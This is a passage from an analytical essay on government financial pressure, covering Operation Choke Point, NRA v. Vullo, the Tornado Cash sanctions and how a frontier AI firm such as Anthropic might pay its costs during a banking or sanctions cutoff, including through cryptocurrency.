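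The reviews disagree more about motive than about events. Quite possibly, every subpoena was justified and lawful businesses still lost their accounts as a result. The department knew that a subpoena to one bank alarms others. In August 2013 the head of its consumer protection branch agreed to brief a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and wrote to colleagues that it was important to be "getting the message out" about the department's interest in online payday lenders. By July 2015 the department had sued only three financial institutions, but many more had changed their behavior.

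The gun dealers' case is the hardest to settle because the House staff relied on individual complaints and the inspector general looked at a small sample of banks under one regulator. Some bankers told the inspector general that they thought the FDIC discouraged business with merchants on the list, although nobody had told them so. That impression would be enough to explain the gun dealers' letters without any secret instruction.

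### How much harm the listed businesses suffered

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the effects. It uses confidential Federal Reserve records of business loans above $1 million to compare lending by targeted and untargeted banks to 5,670 firms in the listed industries, before and after the operation. Targeted banks cut the credit they had promised to small and medium-sized firms (assets under $250 million) by about 9.5 percent. These firms also got slightly shorter loans and had to put up collateral more often, while large firms saw no significant change.

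Most of the firms then started borrowing on similar terms from banks that the operation had not targeted. On average, their total credit, profits and investment did not change. Only small firms that were already heavily in debt ended up with somewhat less credit. Some large, profitable firms borrowed more, perhaps to protect themselves against losing another bank.

This result has important limits. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded payday lenders, the group officials disliked most. Because the official list of targeted banks is secret, they worked out which banks were on it largely from an expert report filed in the lenders' lawsuit. Their data cover loans but not payment accounts, and a company that can borrow elsewhere may still struggle if nobody will process its card sales. They also say they cannot tell what would have happened if the government had targeted every bank at once. In the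 University of Rochester's account of the research, the team concludes that such pressure probably won't work unless it is broad and coordinated.

Payday lenders had a harder time because many banks dropped them together. In June 2014 their trade association and several large lenders sued the FDIC and other regulators. The OCC, which always denied taking part, says the lenders eventually dropped it from the case without a settlement. The FDIC settled in May 2019 after court-ordered mediation, according to the lenders' announcement on PR Newswire, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Agrees to Settlement in Operation Choke Point Lawsuit*. In its *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* and an accompanying letter, the agency acknowledged that "certain employees acted in a manner inconsistent with FDIC policies" toward payday lenders. It promised more training for its examiners,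 but the letter offered the lenders no money.

By then the operation was long over. The FDIC had withdrawn its list in 2014, and since January 2015 it had required staff to put any recommendation to close an account in writing. In 2019 it reported that its regional directors had recorded none since the rule began. In August 2017, under an administration that had taken office that January, the Justice Department told Congress that all of its Choke Point investigations of banks had ended and that the initiative "will not be undertaken again", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Justice Department Formally Ends ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2017). Lenders who lost their accounts in 2013 waited four years for the program to end and six for the FDIC's admission.

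### What officials may now say to a bank

The Supreme Court set a limit on this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* on May 30, 2024. Maria Vullo had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and many banks. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she sent them letters urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

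The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Under the ruling, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, officials may still criticize a group and argue that others should avoid it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes convincing a company from coercing it. To tell the two apart, judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

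By this test, Senator Lieberman was probably within his rights in 2010. He had no regulatory power over Visa and, as far as anyone has shown, made no threats. The ruling would not have helped the payday lenders either, because the FDIC objected to their loans, which are not speech protected by the First Amendment. An AI firm would have a case if officials targeted it for what it had said or for refusing on principle to do certain work. It would also need evidence of a threat, which a banker might be reluctant to provide against the bank's regulator.

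The NRA has so far gained little from its victory. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right (Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025)). The judges pointed to the loose connection between enforcing valid laws against an insurer and harming the NRA's speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Immunity would not stop an AI firm from seeking an injunction, but it means that an official who pressures a bank runs little risk of having to pay damages personally.

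President Trump went further in an August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. He gave regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance. He also told them to look for banks that had dropped customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to punish those banks, with fines if necessary. Banks now also face pressure to keep unpopular accounts open, since closing one can lead to an inquiry.

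In April 2026, the OCC and FDIC issued a rule that made part of this binding. The OCC announced it to bank executives and examiners in *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule bars agency staff from pushing banks to close accounts for political reasons and from taking any supervisory action designed to punish lawful political activity or protected speech. The draft referred to the views of a "supervisor", but the agencies widened the final text to cover bias by anyone at the agency. To justify the rule, they reported that a bank's reputation rating did not help predict whether it would fail once they accounted for its other ratings (FDIC). The Federal Reserve took comments on its own proposal until April 27, and the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine expected the final version to resemble the other two agencies' rule.

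Under these rules, an FDIC examiner could no longer write letters about payday lenders like the ones the inspector general found. The Justice Department could still send the subpoenas, because the rule applies only to bank regulators and the department's 2017 promise is not a law. A future president could revoke the executive order in a day, although reversing the rule would take months. An AI firm in a dispute with the White House would rely on agencies whose heads the president appoints.

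### Which customers banks drop easily, and whether an AI firm is one

A frontier AI firm is a much more valuable customer to its bank than WikiLeaks or the small firms on the FDIC's list were. It keeps large deposits, pays fees for loans and share sales, and has suppliers and investors who are often clients of the same bank. A bank that has lent the firm a billion dollars also risks not being repaid if it closes the account that the firm uses to pay its bills. The finding that targeted banks did not cut lending to large firms, even in industries that the government had singled out, suggests that these considerations matter.

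Some of the other things that hurt WikiLeaks could also hurt an AI firm. PayPal decided without a court ruling that WikiLeaks encouraged illegal activity. If criminals use a firm's models to break into computers or run scams, a payment company could invoke the same kind of clause against the firm. Officials can also label a single company rather than a whole industry, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it named Anthropic a supply chain risk and told contractors to stop dealing with it. A firm that sells millions of subscriptions paid by card depends on Visa and Mastercard as much as WikiLeaks did, though its business customers can pay by wire or through a reseller.

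A large AI firm could have trouble replacing a bank that stopped lending to it. The companies that Sachdeva and colleagues studied could replace a targeted bank because many banks can make a loan of a few million dollars. Only a handful can arrange the tens of billions that a large data center project may need, and officials could quickly contact all of them. Those banks could turn down the next loan as too risky without closing any accounts, and the firm would find it difficult to prove that politics played any part.

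## Sanctions on software: Tornado Cash

In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list. The mixer's core consisted of programs that ran on thousands of other people's computers and that no one controlled by then. It had no licenses or profits to protect, unlike the payment companies that dropped WikiLeaks and the banks in Operation Choke Point. The listing tested whether a service could survive sanctions by running on a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency. The programs kept working, but the number of transactions fell by almost three-quarters. In late 2024 an appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. By then a Dutch court had sentenced one of the developers to more than five years in prison.

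### Programs that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash ran mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. Ethereum stores programs as well as payments. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out automatically when someone meets the conditions in the code. A group of developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev uploaded the first Tornado Cash contracts in 2019.

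The most important contracts were pools that each took deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether. A depositor received a kind of password for withdrawing the same amount later to a different address. Anyone could see the deposits and withdrawals on the public record, but not which deposit belonged to which withdrawal. A pool holding only one person's money gave no privacy, because the next withdrawal was obviously theirs, but with a thousand depositors an observer had a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose it was.

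At first the developers could change the pools' code. Judge Don Willett (2024) recounts in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that they gave up that power in 2020. More than 1,100 people took part in an online "trusted setup ceremony", after which at least 20 contracts, including the pools, were immutable, so nobody could alter or remove them. The developers then created an organization whose members could vote using a crypto token called TORN. Members could pay for new features but had no power over the pools.

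Almost everything around the pools was run by companies and individuals that a government could act against. Most users used the pools through a website, which went offline after the listing. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosted the code, took it down and suspended the developers' accounts. It restored the code after OFAC explained that Americans could still work with it as long as they didn't use the mixer. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. Some large exchanges blocked transactions with those addresses.

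Tornado Cash also had relayers, independent operators who paid the network's fee for a user's withdrawal and charged a commission. The developers could have disconnected the contract that kept the register of relayers, because they had never made it immutable. But relayers were optional, so someone with enough technical skill could still use the pools without the website, a relayer or an exchange.

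### Why OFAC listed it

The U.S. Treasury (2022) said on August 8, 2022, that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash since 2019. Over $455 million of this came from the largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time, by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group already under US sanctions. Another $96 million came from a theft in June 2022, and at least $7.8 million from one six days before the listing. These three thefts account for about 8 percent of the $7 billion, and the Treasury didn't explain the rest in its announcement.

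The mixer also had lawful users. Tyler Almeida, one of six people who later sued the Treasury, had used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the donation to him. According to Willett, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering, which suggests that most of it did not, though some links may have gone undetected.

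The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to adopt effective controls against criminals. This would be a reasonable complaint about a company, but nobody could add controls to Tornado Cash's pools, though the people who ran the website could have screened visitors.

The listing covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Americans could no longer use the mixer, and those with money in a pool needed a license from OFAC to take it out. Because nobody can refuse an incoming cryptocurrency transfer, a stranger could put an American in technical violation of the sanctions by sending them a few dollars from a pool. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the listing with a new one that also relied on its North Korea sanctions. OFAC now described Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, its other developers and the token holders' organization, according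 to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025).

The code was public, so anyone could also copy it. Jerry Brito, then head of the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, told Fortune (2022) that someone would no doubt release a version under a new name, though he expected it to take a while to attract money. A new pool starts with no other depositors to hide among, so a copy of Tornado Cash would have offered almost no privacy at first.

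### What happened to use

The best evidence on the effects comes from *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They collected every deposit and withdrawal in the active ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weeks before and after August 8, 2022. They also looked at the price of TORN and at who had processed the transactions.

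Investors apparently did not expect the listing. The combined value of all TORN tokens peaked at about $40 million the day before and fell by around 60 percent within days. After adjusting for bitcoin and ether prices, the study estimates that the tokens' value was about $15 million lower in the four weeks after the listing than in the four weeks before, and about $41 million lower when a full year on each side is compared. The price did not recover from the sanctions before the study ended. It also fell by 40 percent in May 2023, when an attacker took over the token holders' organization and could have made the tokens worthless, but it recovered from that drop when the attacker gave up control.

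Use of the pools also fell sharply and stayed low:

| Weekly average | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits fell in pools of every size. The 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, took in about 16,000 ether less each week.

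Users rushed to withdraw money from the pools after the announcement, but balances then climbed again and in most pools came near or rose above their earlier peaks. On average, the 0.1-ether pool held 154 ether more after the listing than before, the 1-ether pool 575 more and the 10-ether pool 1,627 more. The 100-ether pool held 4,314 ether less, so the average combined balance of the four pools fell by about 2,000 ether.

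A pool's balance can recover even as fewer people use it, because the balance depends only on the difference between deposits and withdrawals. A pool that receives 100 deposits in a week and pays out 95 withdrawals grows by five deposits. If deposits then fall to 25 a week and withdrawals to 15, it grows by ten. Something like this seems to have happened in 2023, when far fewer people used Tornado Cash but more of what they deposited stayed there.

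The averages overstate the recovery. The pre-listing average includes early 2020, when Tornado Cash was new and its pools can't have held much, so it is a low baseline. A large balance also doesn't prove there are many users, because one person can make many deposits. The number of new addresses stayed low until the end of 2023, and Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still worked but offered less privacy than before.

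It is hard to tell how much of the fall in use came from people obeying the law and how much from the exchanges' refusals and the loss of the website. The study also couldn't separate Americans, who had to comply, from foreigners, who mostly didn't have to. Its comparison of transactions doesn't account for the 2022 slump in cryptocurrency prices, although use fell too suddenly for the slump to explain much of the fall.

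### Builders and proposers

A deposit or withdrawal takes effect only when it becomes part of a block, a batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record about every 12 seconds. The people who assemble these blocks could therefore have enforced the sanctions by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions.

For each block, the network randomly chooses a proposer from those who have put up ether as a security deposit. Since Ethereum adopted this system in September 2022, most proposers have taken their blocks from specialists called builders. A builder selects the transactions and offers the proposer a payment for using the block. The proposer can see who built the block and how much the builder will pay, but not what is in it. Proposers who want to avoid Tornado Cash can choose builders who leave out its transactions, or take blocks only from intermediaries that screen for them.

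Anyone may build or propose blocks, but a few companies do most of this work. In the New York Fed study, twelve builders made about 79 percent of the blocks, and two proposers accounted for 40 percent.

In the first year after the listing, several large builders regularly included Tornado Cash transactions. The share of blocks with at least one such transaction was roughly 0.7 percent in September 2022 and rose slowly from there. The share was low mainly because there were few such transactions to include.

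On August 17, 2023, a federal trial judge in Texas upheld the sanctions. Toward the end of that month, builders that accounted for 89 percent of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. From then until the study ended in December, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders included. Titan had made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February.

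A single willing builder, Titan, was enough to keep the service going. Titan built about a tenth of all blocks, or roughly one every two minutes, so a user whom every other builder refused would not have had to wait long. Brownworth and colleagues call this dependence on one builder fragile, and Titan could have changed its mind. Still, a Tornado Cash transaction fails only if everyone who could put it in a block refuses, whereas a bank transfer fails if any bank along the route refuses it.

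Proposers didn't change their behavior after the court ruling. The two largest proposers accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout the study, while some others never did. About 7,500 computers keep copies of Ethereum's record. Their operators could in theory have rejected blocks containing sanctioned transactions, but the study found no sign that anyone tried.

Those who kept processing the transactions don't seem to have done it for the money. Priority fees, the extra amounts that users pay for quick processing, were up to 23 percent lower in blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction. The study therefore concludes, by elimination, that those who continued had philosophical reasons. The evidence also fits a more ordinary explanation, that many proposers thought the sanctions did not apply to them or did not think about the matter at all. Legal doubt clearly mattered to the builders,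 since so many of them changed course within weeks of the ruling.

### Why the appeals court ruled against OFAC

On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling. IEEPA allows the president to block only property in which a foreigner has an interest. The trial judge had accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its contracts were property, and that the token holders' organization had an interest in them because it profited from the service. All three appeals judges found that the immutable contracts were not property, so they didn't need to decide the other two points.

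Willett, who wrote the opinion, argued that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury pointed out that OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that smart contracts of this kind are not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and there was nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He saw the pools as tools that people could use to provide a service, not as a service themselves, because a service involves human effort.

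The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, and it leaves open whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an entity. Willett distinguished unchangeable contracts from those that someone still controls, because developers can disconnect the latter and arguably own them. He acknowledged that criminals would benefit from software that OFAC could not block, but thought updating the 1977 law was up to Congress.

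OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21, 2025, before the trial court put the ruling into effect. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury as citing "novel legal and policy issues". The department argued that the lawsuit was pointless because the users already had everything they could have won. The users objected that OFAC could list Tornado Cash again. Greenbacker and colleagues, lawyers at Paul Hastings, thought OFAC was trying to avoid a judgment that might limit its powers further. At the end of April, the trial judge ruled for the users anyway and barred OFAC from enforcing the listing.

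The sanctions had been in force for 31 months. For most of that time, builders, exchanges and ordinary users had to decide how to respond to a listing that turned out to be unlawful, and most complied or avoided Tornado Cash.

### The developers on trial

Authorities could reach the developers more easily than the pools. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in the same week as the listing, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023 with money laundering and sanctions violations. *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* (Lang, 2025) reports that the charges concerned more than $1 billion, including money for the Lazarus Group. OFAC also sanctioned Semenov by name and, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025),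 kept him on the list when it removed the website and the contracts.

Storm denied the charges and went on trial in New York in July 2025. On August 6 the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on both. He asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

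The Fifth Circuit's ruling gave Storm little protection because it concerned what OFAC may block, not a developer's criminal liability. Prosecuting him could not close the pools either. The prosecution's main practical effect is probably to discourage other programmers from building and promoting similar services.

### Still running, with a flaw that nobody can fix

People were still using Tornado Cash at the end of 2026. Its four pools held about $444 million in early December, according to the news site The Block, cited in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). At an ether price of around $1,450, that was roughly 300,000 ether, more than twice the pre-sanctions average implied by the New York Fed study's figures. This balance, like the earlier ones, doesn't show how many people were using the pools.

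The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, urged users to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash. According to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), the foundation considers the service's cryptography open to attack by today's computers, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

The developers of Tornado Cash can't repair this flaw as a company would, because in 2020 they put the pools beyond their own control. They could publish new contracts, but they can't move the money out of the old ones for its owners, who have to withdraw it themselves. The flaw may well leave less money in the pools than the sanctions did.

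### What an AI firm needs that Tornado Cash did not

The pools outlasted the sanctions partly because they cost almost nothing to maintain. Users paid the network fees for their own transactions, and the computers that ran the pools were running Ethereum anyway. The pools kept paying out after the developers stopped work or went to prison.

A frontier AI firm has to pay staff and landlords, and it needs an enormous number of chips. If its data centers close, customers lose access to its models the same day. The firm could not avoid this by putting its models on a blockchain such as Ethereum, where thousands of computers repeat the same calculations to check one another. That works for verifying a password and paying out some ether, but it would be far too slow and expensive for running a large AI model.

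The AI firm would also depend on people who are more likely to comply than those who handled Tornado Cash transactions. In the New York Fed study, cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users and weaker among builders and proposers, who were further from the original transaction. The operators who only kept copies of the record did nothing. Many of these people handled Tornado Cash transactions among many others, without dealing with anyone at Tornado Cash. A cloud provider has a contract with the AI firm, knows exactly which chips the firm is using and sends it a bill, so it would struggle to claim it didn't know its customer was on a sanctions list.

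One refusal would also do more damage to a firm than to Tornado Cash. Titan Builder could replace all the other large builders because a Tornado Cash transaction takes up very little room in a block. If a firm's main cloud provider dropped it, a provider with a tenth of the capacity could not take over the work, even if that provider was willing to defy the government.

The *Van Loon* ruling would not help an AI firm either. Willett's reasons for finding that the pools were not property would all count against the firm, because it owns its models, can change or withdraw them, and sells access to them under real contracts with customers. It would have to rely on its arguments about foreign ownership and constitutional rights.

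The closest thing an AI firm has to an immutable contract is an openly released model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. Nobody could recall every copy, so people with enough chips of their own could keep running the model after a cutoff, as people kept using the pools. But this would bring the firm no income to fund training its next model. A cutoff could therefore put the firm out of business even while people continued to use its last open model.

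## Whether an AI firm could pay its bills in cryptocurrency

The Tornado Cash pools cost almost nothing to keep running, but a frontier AI firm spends heavily every day. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its securities filings show roughly how much such a firm would have to move. In the third quarter of 2026, its costs were about $158 million a day, excluding the largest non-cash items. More than two-thirds of that was for compute. Cryptocurrency markets can handle sums of this size, and Russian companies have moved such sums through them under sanctions. Anthropic's bigger problem would be that most of its money goes to a few US companies, which could not accept payment in any form from a firm under blocking sanctions.

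### What Anthropic spends in a day

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to the end of September, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, or $190 million a day.

Some of those costs used no cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) lists $1.07 billion of stock-based pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions from a program that matches employees' donations. Without these two items, the total falls to $14.5 billion. The cash Anthropic paid out could have been lower, because the accounts probably include depreciation on equipment it had already bought. It could also have been higher if Anthropic paid for computing capacity in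 advance.

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. That was more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the whole first half of the year (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)).

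Anthropic's payroll has to be estimated from its revenue per employee, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts at more than $6.6 million. If that figure uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, Anthropic had at most about 10,300 employees. Assuming average cash pay of $500,000 a year, that many employees would cost about $14 million a day.

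| Cost | Third quarter of 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | $108 million |
| Cash pay (rough estimate) | $1.3 billion | $14 million |
| Everything else | $3.3 billion | $36 million |
| **Total without the two non-cash items** | **$14.5 billion** | **$158 million** |
| Pay in stock | $1.07 billion | $12 million |
| Matched donations | $1.96 billion | $21 million |
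| **All operating costs** | **$17.5 billion** | **$190 million** |

### A reserve that depends on banks

If Anthropic could use its savings, it could cover these costs of $158 million a day for about 27 months without any income. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the October version of the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June.

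The reserve has since grown. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In November it received, before fees, about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026).

If banks froze Anthropic's accounts, the company could not spend this money or buy cryptocurrency with it, just as Apple Daily could not spend its frozen funds. It would have to buy the coins before the freeze and hold them in self-custody. A listed company would have to disclose a holding of that size in its financial statements, so officials would probably learn of the plan before they needed to act.

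The bills are also due to rise. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months (ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). That is about $192 million a day for computing alone. The full commitment is spread over about two decades, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in additional compute payments.

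Anthropic's income is less certain. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending however little it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. To keep them during a cutoff, Anthropic would have to persuade thousands of corporate finance departments to buy cryptocurrency, when most could switch to a rival and pay as usual.

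Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue, cause disruption and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A payment cutoff could do all three, even if the company found another way to pay its suppliers.

### Are the markets large enough?

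The sums in earlier cases were small next to Anthropic's costs. The Canadian truckers' entire bitcoin fund would have covered those costs for seven or eight minutes, and everything in the Tornado Cash pools in December 2026 would have covered them for less than three days.

Stablecoins are better suited to paying bills priced in dollars, and about $300 billion of them were in circulation at the end of 2025. Tether, a company based in El Salvador, had issued more than half, and the US company Circle about a quarter. Anthropic's costs come to nearly $58 billion a year, but it would not need that many tokens at once, because suppliers can exchange them for dollars and others can then reuse them. If each supplier held its tokens for a week, suppliers would together hold about $1.1 billion at any time, less than half a percent of the supply.

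Suppliers would still want dollars in the end, since they have wages and electricity to pay for. Tether says it paid out $7 billion to customers within 48 hours during a market panic in 2022, which would cover more than six weeks of Anthropic's costs. So the stablecoin market could probably handle the firm's payments if the issuers allowed it.

Bitcoin has no issuer that could be asked to freeze it, but large sales lower its price. Bailey and colleagues estimate that a single order to sell $1.5 billion worth, about ten days of Anthropic's costs, would have pushed the price down by 10 percent. Sellers who took more time have done better. In June and July 2024, the German state of Saxony sold almost 50,000 bitcoin that police had seized, for about $2.9 billion, or roughly $120 million a day for a little over three weeks. The price fell during the sale, partly because traders expected other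 large sales, and recovered within weeks. In July 2025, the US-listed firm Galaxy Digital sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for an early investor, and the price dipped by only a few percent.

These sales suggest that the bitcoin market could absorb roughly Anthropic's daily costs, at least for a while. But Saxony and Galaxy's client were lawful sellers who could use regulated firms and wait for good prices. A supplier holding bitcoin from a sanctioned company could not easily sell it through the same firms, and might have to accept a much lower price from a buyer willing to take the risk. Nobody has tried to sell bitcoin at this rate for a year to cover one company's bills.

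### Stablecoin issuers can freeze the money

The firm would probably need stablecoins for most payments, so the government could put pressure on the companies that issue them, such as Tether and Circle. According to AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, Tether froze about $3.3 billion of its tokens at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, and Circle froze about $109 million at 372 addresses. The combined total is about what Anthropic spends in three weeks. Circle generally waits for a legal order, while Tether also acts on informal requests from police.

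Tether used to be less cooperative about sanctions. In August 2022 it declined to freeze the Tornado Cash addresses, saying that no authority had asked it to. In December 2023 it announced that it would freeze tokens at any address on OFAC's list. It has good reason to stay on good terms with the US government, because it keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, much of it held by the New York firm Cantor Fitzgerald. If the government blocked those reserves, Tether might be unable to redeem its tokens.

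Congress has since written the ability to freeze tokens into law. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. It takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest. The Act requires issuers to:

- hold at least one dollar in safe assets, such as bank deposits or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens
- follow the anti-money-laundering rules that apply to financial institutions and run a sanctions compliance program
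- have the technical ability to seize, freeze, destroy or block the transfer of tokens when they receive a lawful order, and obey such orders

The order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and be open to review or appeal. An AI firm could challenge the order, but the issuer could freeze its tokens in the meantime. Foreign issuers that want US exchanges to offer their tokens must also be able to obey US orders. If an issuer refuses to obey, the Treasury can bar those exchanges from trading its tokens.

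Some stablecoins have no company in full control. The best known, Dai, has a supply of a few billion dollars. Its reserves have included large amounts of Circle's tokens, which Circle can freeze. A firm that used Dai for all its payments would also stand out far more than any other user.

### Suppliers that cannot take any currency

A blocking sanctions listing would particularly harm Anthropic because its largest compute suppliers are American. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of its commitments, and that its deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. An OFAC listing would require these companies to stop supplying Anthropic, even if it offered to pay a year in advance in bitcoin.

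If a court has instead frozen the firm's bank accounts, or banks have dropped it of their own accord, a cloud company might be allowed to accept cryptocurrency. But it could also supply compute on credit, unless the order forbade it. Anthropic's compute costs about $3.2 billion a month, and several of the world's richest companies could share the burden of extending that credit. Some of them have a stake in its survival, since Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the buyers in November's private share sale. Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models could also subtract its share of that income from its compute bill, so that little money had to be transferred. An order that covered debts owed to the firm might forbid this too.

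Cryptocurrency would therefore be most useful if dealing with the firm stayed legal, but no bank would serve it and its suppliers would no longer wait to be paid. That could happen during a long campaign of informal pressure. Rijo notes that in the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half its compute bill, under short-term commitments. Those suppliers have less to lose by leaving than a cloud company that built a data center for Anthropic, so they might be the first to insist on payment.

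People also rent out computer chips for cryptocurrency on online markets. Aethir, one of the largest, reported revenue of about $40 million for the third quarter of 2025, which would have covered about nine hours of Anthropic's compute bill a year later. Akash, an older market, was taking in about $1 million a quarter. These markets could grow quickly if a large customer arrived, but not to the size Anthropic needs within the few weeks a cutoff would allow. Much of their hardware is also scattered across many sites, whereas training a frontier model requires many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Many of the chips' owners are in the United States or buy from US manufacturers, so a sanctions listing would discourage them as well.

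### Garantex and A7A5

The best evidence that companies can move very large sums in cryptocurrency under sanctions comes from Russia. Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange that operated mostly from Moscow, stayed in business for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022. The US Justice Department says it handled at least $96 billion of transactions after April 2019, an average of about $44 million a day.

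On March 6, 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized the web addresses and servers of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex and froze more than $26 million. Tether also froze about $28 million of its tokens held by Garantex, which then suspended its service. US prosecutors charged two of the exchange's administrators, and Indian police arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, a few days later.

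According to the US Treasury, people from Garantex soon set up a new exchange, Grinex, and moved customers' funds to it using a new stablecoin, A7A5, whose value follows the ruble. Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank that serves the defense industry, holds the ruble deposits that back the token. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues it on behalf of A7, a Russian payments business whose main owners are Promsvyazbank and Ilan Shor, a businessman who fled Moldova after a conviction for bank fraud.

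The tracing firm Chainalysis counted more than $93 billion of A7A5 transactions in less than a year. That is over $250 million a day, well above Anthropic's costs, but the comparison overstates A7A5's capacity for real payments. Only about half a billion dollars' worth of tokens existed, so on average each one changed hands nearly 200 times. Some of this was probably traders swapping the same tokens back and forth. However, Chainalysis found that people used A7A5 mainly on weekdays, as they would if businesses were paying for imports, so a good part of the volume may have been real trade.

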